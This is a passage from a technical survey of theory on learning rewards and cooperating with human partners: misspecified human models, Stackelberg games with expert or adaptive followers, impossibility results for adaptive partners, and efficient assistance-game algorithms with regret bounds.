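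Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a nearly correct model of a person can, in the worst case, lead a learner to infer a very wrong reward. They construct a person who follows the assumed model almost everywhere but who, under one particular reward, is far more likely than the model predicts to take the actions the learner happens to observe. The assumed model and the true one make nearly identical predictions overall, but the learner would infer very different rewards from them. Real people, however, are unlikely to be biased in exactly the places where the learner looks.

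Their positive result assumes that the true model and the assumed one are both *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters $\theta$. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a parameter rises, it can't become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\tilde{\theta} - \theta^*\right\|^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde{\pi})\right]$$

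where $\tilde{\theta}$ is the estimate, $c$ measures how strong the log-concavity is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions $\tilde{\pi}$ are from the person's behaviour $\pi^*$. A better model therefore gives a better guarantee. However, the right-hand side doesn't shrink with more data, so a fixed error in the model can leave a fixed error in the reward.

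In simulations by Hong and colleagues, the simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, cared too little about the future or were still learning the task. Small errors in the learner's model of the person led to small errors in the reward it inferred. Hong and colleagues also collected play from ten people in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved as its model came closer to how these people played. These results are encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number in each experiment, which leaves few ways to be badly wrong.

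Skalse and Abate's 2024 analysis covers every possible reward function and reaches much more pessimistic conclusions. They use a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and is zero when two functions rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if the learner is wrong by any amount about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

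This is because large rewards can cancel out. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even with the right behavioural model, choices in one environment don't reveal a *potential*, which works like a bonus for entering a state and a loss on leaving it that cancels the bonus after discounting. Suppose someone gets 90 on entering a room and loses 100 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth $90 - 0.9\times 100 = 0$, so it doesn't affect their choices. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.91 calculates a loss of 1 and expects them to avoid the room. When they don't, it rejects the true reward function. If the amounts are 100 times larger, so is the apparent loss. Similarly, a gamble that wins 99 with probability 1% and otherwise loses 1 is worth nothing on average, but a learner that puts the probability at 2% values it at 1.

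Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, and for measuring the error by the ordinary distance between parameters. Two rewards can be close in that sense and still rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's own distance ignores the size of the rewards, which is a drawback for studying regret. Suppose two people each prefer a different one of two rooms, by 0.004. They behave almost identically, choosing the first room 50.1% and 49.9% of the time for $\beta = 1$. They are opposites under this distance, but mistaking one person's reward for the other's loses only 0.004 of reward per choice.

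The two results are compatible because one assumes a well-behaved problem and the other allows rewards that cancel almost exactly. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a narrower set of possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results. The rewards in the 2022 model depend only on the state, which restricts the possible hidden potentials, but how much depends on the transition probabilities.

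### How a modelling error becomes linear regret

The partner's error matters for regret only if it changes the learner's commitment. Suppose a near room is worth 1 and a far room is worth 2, even after discounting for the delay. The short-sighted partner picks the near room 90% of the time if both doors are open. The learner's best commitment is to lock the near room, which gives a reward of 2 in every episode.

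The learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational partner with $\beta = 1$ and begins with even odds on which room is better by 1. Each choice of the near room multiplies the odds that it is better by $e$, and each choice of the far room divides them by $e$. After nine choices of the near room and one of the far room, the learner wrongly favours the near room by $e^8$, or about 3,000 to 1. It then locks the far room, and the pair gets 1 per episode instead of the 1.1 they would have got with both doors open.

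Further episodes don't correct the mistake. With only the near room open, the partner goes there under either hypothesis, so the learner learns nothing. If it reopened both doors, the partner's choices would only make it more confident in the wrong hypothesis. The regret is 1 in every episode, so the total keeps growing. A partner with random slips would have caused only a temporary loss, because more data would have averaged the slips out.

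A milder error of the same kind might add no regret in the long run. If the partner picked the near room only 45% of the time, the evidence would slowly favour the far room, and the learner would settle on the right commitment even though its model was still wrong.

A learner that suspects short-sightedness can also test for it by making both rooms equally close. The partner will then usually choose the one worth 2. This works because the learner can change the maze to test for a specific bias. If the partner could be using any planner, the learner could not infer anything from the new choice.

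*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) analyses an algorithm that helps a person who gives some information the wrong weight. As the person learns the correct weights from experience, an initially accurate estimate of their errors becomes wrong.

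## 2022 to 2024: partners who are too skilled, and partners who are still learning

Learning with a partner can be hard even when the reward isn't hidden. Researchers proved strong negative results for two models from 2023 and 2024 in which the learner observes its own reward after every round, and for one from 2022 in which it knows all the payoffs before play starts. The difficulty in these models comes from the partner, who may correct the learner's mistakes before they show, may still be learning what to do, or may react to everything the learner has done.

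### An expert who hides the learner's mistakes

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower*, study a game with a shared reward and no states. In each round, the learner takes an action $a_t$, and the partner sees it and responds with $b_t$. Both receive the reward $h^*(a_t,b_t)$ plus some noise. The partner knows $h^*$ and always picks the best response for the current round. The learner knows only which family of functions $h^*$ belongs to, but it sees the reward and the partner's action. Its *Stackelberg regret* is

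$$\mathcal{R}(T) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_a\max_b h^*(a,b) - \max_b h^*(a_t,b)\right)$$

This is the shortfall below the best-commitment value, which equals the joint optimum because the partner never errs.

In their main example, a machine chooses a direction $a$, and a human expert either leaves it alone or takes over. The right direction is $\theta$, which the machine doesn't know. Both are vectors of length 1 with $d-1$ entries. If the expert leaves the machine alone, the reward is $\theta\cdot a$, which is 1 for the right direction and falls as $a$ turns away from it. If the expert takes over, the reward is $1-\Delta$. The expert picks whichever is better, so the learner's payoff is

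$$\max\{1-\Delta,\;\theta\cdot a\}$$

With $\Delta = 0.1$, the expert takes over unless the machine is within 26 degrees of the right direction. Any guess outside that range leads to the same takeover and the same reward of 0.9, so the machine can't tell which of these guesses were closer. About one direction in 20 is close enough to give any information if the vectors have three entries, and about one in 30,000 if they have eleven. Without the expert, and ignoring noise, the machine would need only eleven trials, one along each axis, because each would reveal one entry of $\theta$.

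Zhao and colleagues call this the "curse of expertise". They prove that for any $d \geq 4$ there are games of this kind in which every algorithm has, for some $\theta$, a regret of at least the order of

$$T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}$$

The exponent comes from counting directions. The expert leaves the machine alone only within an angle of about $\sqrt{2\Delta}$ of $\theta$, and it takes on the order of $(1/\Delta)^{(d-2)/2}$ guesses to search all directions that finely. Until the machine guesses right, it loses up to $\Delta$ per round. If $\Delta$ is about $T^{-2/(d-2)}$, the search takes all $T$ rounds, and the total loss $\Delta T$ is the bound above. (An informal statement in the paper's introduction has the larger exponent $(d-3)/(d-2)$, which is what the count gives for an angle of $\Delta$ instead of $\sqrt{\Delta}$. A footnote describes a gap of this kind in an earlier proof.)

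For $d = 12$, the bound is $T^{0.8}$. At that rate, halving the average regret takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with four times at the usual $\sqrt{T}$. The learner can still be no-regret. It can make a finite list of reward functions such that every possible one is close to one on the list, find the best action for each listed function, and run a standard bandit algorithm on those actions. This gives regret of order $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, or about $T^{0.93}$ for $d = 12$, even if the learner ignores what the partner does.

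The curse also reduces reward less than the exponent suggests. Over a million rounds with $d = 12$, the hardest $\Delta$ is about 0.06, ignoring constants, so a machine that never finds the right direction still gets 94% of the best possible reward. The takeovers that hide its mistakes also limit the damage, so the danger is greater if the expert later leaves. For example, a self-driving car may have a good record because other drivers brake whenever it changes lanes aggressively, and it will not have learned to stop doing so.

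An expert would teach better by sometimes letting the machine fail, just as the human in the 2016 grid experiment gave up some reward to make the goal clearer. Zhao and colleagues leave open how such an expert should behave when the expert doesn't know the learner's algorithm.

### When the expert's actions help

In other games, watching the partner makes learning much faster. Suppose the reward is $\theta\cdot a + \theta\cdot b$, where all three are vectors of length 1. Both players' best action is then always $\theta$, so the learner can copy the partner. If it sees the partner's actions with noise, it copies their average. After $t$ rounds the average is about $\sqrt{d/t}$ from $\theta$, and the reward lost is half the square of that distance. These losses add up to a multiple of $\log T$, and allowing for unlucky noise multiplies the total by another logarithm, so the regret is of order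 $\log^2 T$. A learner that saw only the rewards would have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

Copying isn't enough if the two agents need to do different things. Suppose the reward is

$$\max\{0,\;\theta_a\cdot a-\Delta\} + \theta_b\cdot b$$

and the learner knows only that $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are close. The learner's part of the reward is flat for most directions, as in the curse example. But the partner always plays $\theta_b$, so one look at the partner tells the learner roughly where to search. With $\Delta = 0.6$, it is enough if the two directions are within 26 degrees of each other. The learner can then restrict itself to directions where its part of the reward isn't flat, and its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$.

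Zhao and colleagues don't consider a learner that sees the partner's actions but no rewards. Their examples nevertheless show what would happen to it:

| Game | Learner sees rewards and actions | Rewards only | Actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert takes over | at least $T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}$ | at least $T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}$ | at least $T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}$ |
| Learner can copy | $\log^2 T$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\log^2 T$ |
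| Partner's action is a hint | $\sqrt{T}$ | at least $T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}$ | linear in the worst case |

The lower bound in the first row applies without rewards too, since less information can't help the learner. The copying method in the second row never uses the rewards. In the third row, the partner repeats the same action forever, so a learner without rewards never gets more than the initial hint. If it copies the partner, it may lose up to 0.1 in every round.

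The learner also has to choose informative actions. In a variant of the curse example, the machine can do nothing for a round, and the partner then plays $\theta$ openly. One idle round would therefore reveal $\theta$ and lose only half a point. An *upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) algorithm, which always picks the action with the highest plausible reward, never does this, because doing nothing can't earn the maximum under any hypothesis. It keeps guessing directions instead. The greedy commitments in the 2022 algorithms have a similar weakness.

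### Two agents who learn separately

The expert knows the reward function from the start, but someone using a recommender system may still be learning what they like while the system learns what to recommend. Donahue and colleagues (2024) study such pairs in *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*. A leader picks an action $a$, and a follower sees it and picks $b$. Each then observes only its own noisy reward, whose mean is $v_1(a,b)$ for the leader and $v_2(a,b)$ for the follower. The two may want different things, and the aim is low regret for both.

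The usual benchmark is what each side would earn in the *Stackelberg equilibrium*, where the leader picks its best action given that the follower responds perfectly. Two nearly identical games show why this is too demanding. Each cell gives the leader's average reward and then the follower's:

| | Follower plays $b_1$ | Follower plays $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays $a_1$ | 0.6, 0.001 | 0.2, and either 0 or 0.002 |
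| Leader plays $a_2$ | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If the uncertain number is 0, the follower's best response to $a_1$ is $b_1$, so the leader should play $a_1$. The benchmarks are then 0.6 for the leader and 0.001 for the follower. If the number is 0.002, the follower's best response to $a_1$ is $b_2$, which is bad for the leader, so the leader should play $a_2$. The benchmarks are then 0.5 for the leader and 0.6 for the follower.

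The rewards have noise with a standard deviation of 1. Even if the pair spent 10,000 rounds on the uncertain cell, its estimate of the cell's mean reward would typically be off by 0.01, five times the difference between the games. The pair therefore has to behave almost identically in both. If it always plays $a_2$, the leader loses 0.1 per round in the first game, and if it always plays $a_1$, the follower loses about 0.6 per round in the second. With the best mixture, one side still loses almost 0.09 per round in one of the games. In a longer interaction the difference between the games can be even smaller, so no pair of algorithms can guarantee sublinear regret for both sides, even if a single program controls both agents and sees both rewards.

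### A benchmark that tolerates small errors

Donahue and colleagues therefore lower the benchmark to allow for the other side's errors. Let $\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(a)$ be the follower's responses to $a$ that are within $\varepsilon$ of its best one. The leader's *γ-tolerant benchmark* is

$$\beta_1 = \inf_{\varepsilon\leq\gamma}\left(\max_a\min_{b\in\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(a)}v_1(a,b)+\varepsilon\right)$$

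The term in brackets is what the leader can secure if the follower picks the worst of its nearly optimal responses for the leader, plus $\varepsilon$. The added $\varepsilon$ keeps the benchmark from falling too easily, and $\gamma$ limits how large an error it can excuse. The follower's benchmark is

$$\beta_2 = \inf_{\varepsilon\leq\gamma}\left(\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon}\max_b v_2(a,b)+\varepsilon\right)$$

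Here $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon$ contains every leader action that, with a favourable response from $\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(a)$, would come within $\varepsilon$ of what the leader can secure.

The leader's benchmark drops from 0.6 to 0.501 in the first game, and the follower's drops from 0.6 to 0.003 in the second. A pair that always plays $a_2$ and $b_1$ now has almost no regret in either game. But this benchmark can be very lenient, since the follower in the second game could earn 0.003 per round instead of 0.6 and still have no regret.

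Some standard algorithms fail to reach even this benchmark. An agent using *explore-then-commit* tries each action equally often, then sticks with the one that did best. Suppose the leader's reward from $a_1$ is 0.6 if the follower plays $b_1$ and 0.2 if the follower plays $b_2$, while its reward from $a_2$ is 0.5 or 0.4 respectively. The follower's rewards are 0.2 lower in each case, so both prefer $a_1$ with $b_1$. If both explore at the same time, the leader sees an average of 0.4 from $a_1$ and 0.45 from $a_2$, and commits to $a_2$. The follower later settles on $b_1$, but the leader has stopped experimenting, so both lose 0.1 per round from then on.

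The remedy is for the leader to wait. It lets the follower practise on each of the leader's actions, discards the rewards from that period, and only then starts to learn. With $A$ leader actions and $B$ follower actions, both sides then have regret of order

$$(AB\log T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

against the tolerant benchmarks, provided $\gamma$ isn't too small. The leader doesn't need to see the follower's actions, and the follower may use any algorithm that gets close to its best responses quickly enough.

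No pair of algorithms can improve on $T^{2/3}$ regret in general. In the hardest games, the pair can only tell apart two cases that differ by $\delta$ by trying a bad combination of actions about $1/\delta^2$ times, losing about half a point each time. If it doesn't, one partner loses on the order of $\delta$ in every round. The two losses are about equal when $\delta = T^{-1/3}$, where each is of order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, for example, this $\delta$ is 0.01, and the pair must choose between 10,000 bad trials and a loss of about 0.01 in every round.

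### What changes when the reward is shared

The two lower bounds depend on outcomes that are almost equal for the follower but very different for the leader. Donahue and colleagues measure this disagreement with

$$L^* = \max_{x\neq y}\frac{|v_i(x)-v_i(y)|}{|v_j(x)-v_j(y)|}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are two outcomes, each consisting of one action by the leader and one by the follower. The maximum also covers both ways of assigning $i$ and $j$ to the two agents. If $L^*$ is bounded and the leader knows an upper limit for it, both sides can get regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, against the original Stackelberg benchmark. The leader uses a UCB algorithm with wider margins for the follower's errors. (The rate is also $\sqrt{T}$ for an even weaker benchmark that excuses each side's own errors as well, but the proof requires the follower to use a particular algorithm and the leader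 to see its actions.)

With a shared reward, $L^* = 1$, so the linear and $T^{2/3}$ lower bounds don't apply and no tolerant benchmark is needed. Explore-then-commit can still fail, however. In the example of that failure, the two agents' rewards differ only by a constant of 0.2, so they have no conflict of interest, yet the pair still gets stuck. A learner that judges its actions while a person is still practising can reach the wrong conclusion even when their goals agree.

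The $\sqrt{T}$ algorithm compares observed rewards, so it doesn't work for a learner that can't see them. That learner is closer to the robot in Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit, which has to use the human's requests to infer what the human has learned.

Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, also study two learners with different rewards. They prove that the leader can have linear regret if both sides use ordinary UCB, because the leader may stop choosing a good action before the follower has learned how to respond to it. More exploration by the leader fixes this. In one version, the leader picks a random action in a fraction of rounds of order $T^{-1/3}$, and the probability that its last action is wrong goes to zero. This is consistent with the linear lower bound because Yu and Chen assume fixed gaps between the best actions and the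 rest, whereas the lower bound uses games whose gaps shrink as $T$ grows.

They also show that a follower who knows both reward functions can gain by responding badly on purpose. In their example, the Stackelberg equilibrium gives the follower 0.1 and the leader 0.3. By punishing the leader's preferred action, the follower makes it look worth only 0.1, and the leader switches to an action that gives the follower 1 and the leader 0.2. A partner who shares the learner's reward has no motive to deceive it this way, but could use the same influence to teach, for instance by leaving a bad action uncorrected so the learner sees its consequences.

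### No algorithm works with every adaptive partner

The follower in these models adapts, but its learning eventually settles. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, ask what a learner can guarantee without assuming that its partner's learning will settle. Their learner knows every payoff, sees the partner's actions and plays the same game forever. It doesn't know the partner's strategy, which may depend on everything that has happened so far.

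*Adaptive regret* is the shortfall from the long-run average reward of the best strategy in a given set. Like the policy regret of Arora and colleagues, it accounts for how the partner would have reacted to that strategy.

Suppose the learner can go to one of two meeting places. It gets 2 if the partner is there, 0 if the partner is at the other place, and 1 if the partner stays at home. One possible partner waits at the first place, but stays at home forever if the learner ever goes to the second. Another does the reverse. Whichever place the learner visits first, one of these partners would stay at home from then on. The best the learner can do is toss a coin and stick with the result, which gives 1.5 on average instead of 2.

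Few people hold a grudge forever, so Loftin and Oliehoek next consider only forgiving partners, whom they call *open-ended*. If the learner sticks to one of the strategies in the set from now on, its long-run average reward will be the same as if it had always played that strategy, whatever it did before. Forgiveness may still take a long time. A partner who goes wherever the learner has gone most often is forgiving, but if the learner has visited one place 1,000 times, it has to visit another 1,001 times before the partner follows. Earlier algorithms have guarantees only if a strategy can be judged from a trial whose length is limited or grows slowly enough, and this partner doesn't meet that condition.

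Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for every algorithm there is a forgiving partner with whom it fails. The game has $N$ options, and the learner gets 1 if both pick the same one and 0 otherwise. The partner's plan depends on the learner's algorithm:

- If the algorithm eventually settles on one option, the partner picks at random until it almost certainly has. From then on, the partner matches only the option on which the algorithm was least likely to settle, and otherwise keeps picking at random. The learner usually gets $1/N$ on average, although it would have got 1 with the option it gave up.
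- If the algorithm never stops switching, the partner works out how long it is likely to stay with its current option and picks at random for slightly longer than that. The partner would then start matching it, but by that time the learner has almost always moved on. Every option would have paid 1 if the learner had been patient enough.

An algorithm may also decide at random whether it will ever settle, and the partner then uses the plan that hurts it more. In every case, the adaptive regret can be made at least as large as any number below

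$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N}\right)^2$$

With ten options, this regret is 0.32 per round, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of options grows. More practice doesn't reduce it, because it is a long-run average.

This partner is a worst case, designed by someone who knows the learner's algorithm. If the reward is shared, the partner also gives up their own reward to frustrate the learner, which no sensible teammate would do. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all partners, but it doesn't show that learning with real people fails. Loftin and Oliehoek also point out that if the learner's algorithm decides at random whether to settle, the partner's strategy may be impossible to program. They leave open whether some program can succeed with every forgiving partner that is also a program.

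The problem doesn't arise in the 2022 model, whose partner has no memory of earlier episodes. For partners with a memory, Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that people adapt for a reason. For example, a partner might use the simplest strategy that is a best response to their beliefs about the learner. Loftin and Oliehoek don't yet have an algorithm for such partners.

### Sensible partners with unfamiliar conventions

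A follow-up paper, *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024), assumes that the partner comes from a group of competent players with private payoffs. Each member does about as well as it would have done by playing the best fixed action against the other side's actual moves, and any two members cooperate well with each other.

These assumptions still aren't enough for a newcomer. The members may identify themselves and signal their preferences with an arbitrary sequence of opening moves. If a newcomer gets the sequence wrong, their partner becomes cautious and stops revealing its preferences.

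The newcomer can learn the handshake from records of members playing together. In Loftin and colleagues' method, it imitates a member for the first few rounds, until the pair is cooperating, and then commits to a strategy against which a competent partner will do at least about as well as before. They measure success by *altruistic regret*, which is how far the partner's payoff falls below what the partner would get in its least favourable efficient equilibrium.

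The newcomer benefits from having to imitate only the opening, because the number of records it needs grows exponentially with the number of rounds it imitates. With two actions per player, the main factor in the bound is 4,096 for five rounds and about $6\times10^{60}$ for 100 rounds. But each record has to include both players' payoffs, so a learner that has never seen the reward function couldn't use the method as it stands.

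### Partners whose memory fades

An opponent's memory is also an obstacle in games with states. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proves that every learner has linear policy regret against some opponent who remembers the learner's past policies and adapts to them.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much a partner may remember before learning becomes impossible. The benchmark is the best sequence of strategies in hindsight, taking into account how the other players would have reacted. Without restrictions on memory, regret can be linear, as in Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem. Regret can be sublinear only if the benchmark strategies do not change too quickly and neither they nor the opponents' strategies depend on a perfect memory of the past.

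Limiting how many rounds a partner can look back isn't enough, because a partner with a memory of one round can still hold a grudge forever. In the meeting example, they could stay at home whenever they stayed at home the day before. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues require the influence of the past to fade. If two histories agree on the last $k$ rounds, the probability of any action after one must be at least $1-\gamma^{k+1}$ times its probability after the other, for some $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and ten identical rounds, the probabilities differ by at most about 0.05%.

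Under these conditions, a player can achieve sublinear regret if it can solve a difficult optimisation problem in each round, which may take too much computation in practice. Liu and colleagues also give a method that avoids this problem, but it requires the opponents to change their strategies slowly, much like the partners in Radanovic and colleagues' work.

The choice of benchmark affects which behaviour counts as good. In one repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who always defect get 0.2 each per round, while players who cooperate at first and then copy each other's last move get 0.6. The copying strategy has linear regret under the ordinary definition, because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned a higher reward. Its regret is sublinear under Liu and colleagues' definition, which takes into account that the other player would have retaliated. In their experiments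 with games such as Stag Hunt, where both players do best if they trust each other, minimising this regret could lead to more cooperation and higher rewards. Their algorithms use the payoffs and the opponents' strategies, so a learner that can't see the reward would first have to infer it from a partner who is reacting to the learner at the same time.

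## 2026: algorithms for a human and an assistant who both learn

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid the problem of an unpredictable partner by designing the learning algorithms for both the human and the assistant. Theirs are the first efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for a repeated version of the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016.

### One round of the game

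Suppose a person wants a different drink every morning. They press one of two buttons, and an assistant sees which button they pressed and brings one of three trays:

| Tray | Drinks |
|---|---|
| A | coffee, water, juice, milk |
| B | tea, coffee, water |
| C | juice, milk, cocoa |

The reward is 1 if the tray holds the drink the person wants, and 0 otherwise. In the general model, nature fixes a sequence of preferences $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ before the game begins. Round $t$ then has three steps:

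1. The human sees the preference $\theta_t$ and takes an action $b_t$.
2. The assistant sees $b_t$ but not $\theta_t$, and takes an action $a_t$.
3. Both receive the reward $r(a_t,b_t;\theta_t)$, which is between 0 and 1.

The assistant sees the reward but not the person's preference. It finds out whether the tray it brought was suitable, but not which drink the person wanted or whether another tray would have been better. If it brings tray A and gets 0, the person may have wanted tea or cocoa. Seeing the reward makes the assistant's task easier than that of the learner in the 2022 model, which never sees one. The game also has no states.

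The human has more information. They know the reward function and see the preference, so after each round they can work out what any other pair of actions would have earned.

The buttons have no meaning at first. If the person presses button 1 for tea, coffee or water and button 2 for the other drinks, the pair always succeeds as long as the assistant brings B for button 1 and C for button 2. The opposite convention works equally well. But if the person follows one convention and the assistant the other, they fail every morning, because B and C have no drinks in common.

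### Assistance regret

Let $\pi^2$ be a human policy, which gives a button for each preference, and $\pi^1$ an assistant policy, which gives a tray for each button. Write $r_t(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ for the reward that these policies would earn in round $t$. The *α-assistance regret* is

$$R^{\alpha}_T = \alpha\,\max_{\pi^1,\pi^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^1,\pi^2) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^1_t,\pi^2_t)$$

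The benchmark is a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. The two policies stay the same even though the preferences may change every morning. Unlike the best-commitment value $V^*$, this benchmark doesn't depend on how the actual human behaves, so a human who plays badly adds to the regret.

The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have sublinear regret for $\alpha = 1-1/e$, or about 63%. Suppose the best pair would have succeeded on 900,000 of a million mornings. The benchmark is then about 569,000 successes. A pair with sublinear regret will eventually do about that well or better, but it may still average up to 0.33 fewer successes per morning than the best pair, however long it practises.

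### A policy as a set of pairs

With $N$ preferences, $k$ human actions and $m$ assistant actions, there are $k^N m^k$ pairs of policies. For 20 drinks, five buttons and ten trays, that is about $10^{19}$, too many to try one by one.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues start from the fact that the human's half is easy to find once the assistant's policy is fixed, because the human simply presses the button that gives the best result. So it is enough to search for a good assistant policy. They write this policy as a set $S$ of button–tray pairs, with one pair for each button. If the human wants $\theta$, the set is worth

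$$V_\theta(S) = \max_{(b,a)\in S} r(a,b;\theta)$$

This value has diminishing returns. Adding tray C serves three more drinks if the assistant doesn't offer any trays yet, but only one more, the cocoa, if it already offers tray A. Functions with this property are called *submodular*, and when the buttons are interchangeable, as they are here, the simple *greedy* method finds a fairly good set. It always adds the tray that serves the most drinks not yet served. It picks A first and then B or C, which serves five of the six drinks, while B and C together would serve all six.

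Each greedy step closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best $k$ trays. After $k$ steps, the greedy set is therefore worth at least a fraction

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^k$$

of the best one. This is 75% for two buttons and 65% for ten, and it never falls below $1-1/e$. *Separating Coverage and Submodular* (2024) credits the guarantee to a 1978 proof by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher.

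The greedy method depends on how often the person wants each drink, which the pair doesn't know in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore use a method from *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (Si Salem, Özcan and colleagues, 2023). It allows fractional plans, such as one that gives half of button 1 to tray B and half to tray C. The relaxed value of such a plan for a drink is the sum of the fractions of all button-and-tray pairs that serve it, capped at 1. If rewards can take values other than 0 and 1, the relaxed value is a weighted sum of such capped totals, one for each reward level. The relaxed value is concave, so standard algorithms for online convex optimisation can choose fractional plans with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Random rounding then turns the fractional plan into a single tray for each button.

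The factor $1-1/e$ comes from the rounding. Suppose both buttons are half B and half C. Only B has tea, but the two halves add up to 1, so the relaxed value counts tea as fully served. The same is true of the other five drinks, so the plan looks as good as the best one. But if the rounding step draws a tray for each button separately, both buttons get C a quarter of the time, so the person can get tea with probability only 3/4. With $k$ buttons that each have a $1/k$ share of the right tray, the probability is again $1-(1-1/k)^k$.

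Si Salem and colleagues prove that for a broad class of submodular functions, suitable rounding keeps at least $1-1/e$ of the relaxed value on average. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that $V_\theta$ belongs to this class. If someone could choose both policies in every round, this method would give regret of order $k\sqrt{T\log m}$ against 63% of the best pair's value.

### Why efficient algorithms can't do better

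The tray problem is a version of *maximum coverage*, where we pick $k$ sets from a collection to cover as many elements as possible. The drinks are the elements, the trays are the sets, and the buttons limit us to $k$ trays. Feige (1998) proved in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible coverage. It is NP-hard even to distinguish the case where some $k$ sets cover every element from the case where no $k$ sets cover more than slightly over 63% of them.

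Suppose a pair of efficient learning algorithms had sublinear regret against 70% of the best pair. We could then use it to tell the two cases apart:

1. Turn the coverage problem into a game with one preference per element, one assistant action per set and $k$ buttons, and draw the preferences at random.
2. Run the algorithms until their average regret is below 0.01.
3. Look at every pair of policies they used, and check what share of the elements each pair serves.

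If some $k$ sets cover everything, the average share is at least 69%, so there is a fixed chance that at least one pair serves 66% or more. If no $k$ sets cover more than 64%, no pair can serve 66%. This test may miss a good cover, but it never reports one that doesn't exist. RP is the class of problems with an efficient randomised test of this kind, so an algorithm that beats 63% would imply RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

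The limit comes from computing time rather than missing information, so it matters only for large problems. With two buttons and three trays, the assistant has nine possible policies, and a computer can easily evaluate them all.

### A stable human and an adaptive assistant

So far, an imaginary coordinator has picked both policies, but in the actual game the human and the assistant choose separately. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the human run the coordinator's algorithm alone. The human can do this because the algorithm needs only the reward function and the past preferences. Each round, the algorithm produces a plan $(\bar{\pi}^1_t,\bar{\pi}^2_t)$ for both sides, and the human plays their half, $\bar{\pi}^2_t$. The assistant doesn't see the plan and has to find its half by trial and error.

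The regret then has two parts:

$$R^{\alpha}_T = \left[\alpha\max_{\pi^1,\pi^2}\sum_t r_t(\pi^1,\pi^2) - \sum_t r_t(\bar{\pi}^1_t,\bar{\pi}^2_t)\right] + \left[\sum_t r_t(\bar{\pi}^1_t,\bar{\pi}^2_t) - \sum_t r_t(\pi^1_t,\bar{\pi}^2_t)\right]$$

The first bracketed term is the coordinator's own regret. The second is the reward the pair loses because the assistant hasn't yet worked out its half of the plan.

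This second loss depends on how often the plan changes, since a change can give the buttons new meanings. Low ordinary regret doesn't prevent this loss. Suppose the assistant has only trays B and C, all six drinks are equally common, and the plan swaps the meanings of the two buttons halfway through the game. An assistant that keeps bringing B for button 1 and C for button 2 succeeds every time in the first half and fails every time in the second. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because no fixed policy would have done better over the whole game.

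The assistant therefore needs low *tracking regret*, which compares it with a policy that may change between $p$ segments of the game:

$$R^{\text{track}}_T(p) = \max\;\sum_{i=1}^{p}\;\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{segment } i} r_t(\pi^{1,i},\bar{\pi}^2_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^1_t,\bar{\pi}^2_t)$$

The maximum is over all ways to divide the game into $p$ segments and to pick a policy $\pi^{1,i}$ for each. In the example with swapped buttons, the tracking regret for $p = 2$ is half of all rounds. If the plan stays within $S$ segments with probability at least $1-\delta$, the total regret satisfies

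$$R^{\alpha}_T \;\leq\; \text{coordinator's regret} + R^{\text{track}}_T(S) + \delta T$$

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues write in their abstract that the assistant can use any no-regret algorithm, but their theorem requires one with low tracking regret.

The suggested assistant runs a separate copy of an algorithm called Fixed-Share for each button, and updates only the copy for the button the human has just pressed. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) describes Fixed-Share as exponential weighting with weight sharing. With plain exponential weighting, if B has been right for a button 1,000 times and C never, C has to be right about 1,000 times before the algorithm prefers it. Fixed-Share redistributes a little of the total weight among all options after every round, so C never falls that far behind. The assistant's tracking regret is of order

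$$k\sqrt{m\,T\,p\,\log(mT)}$$

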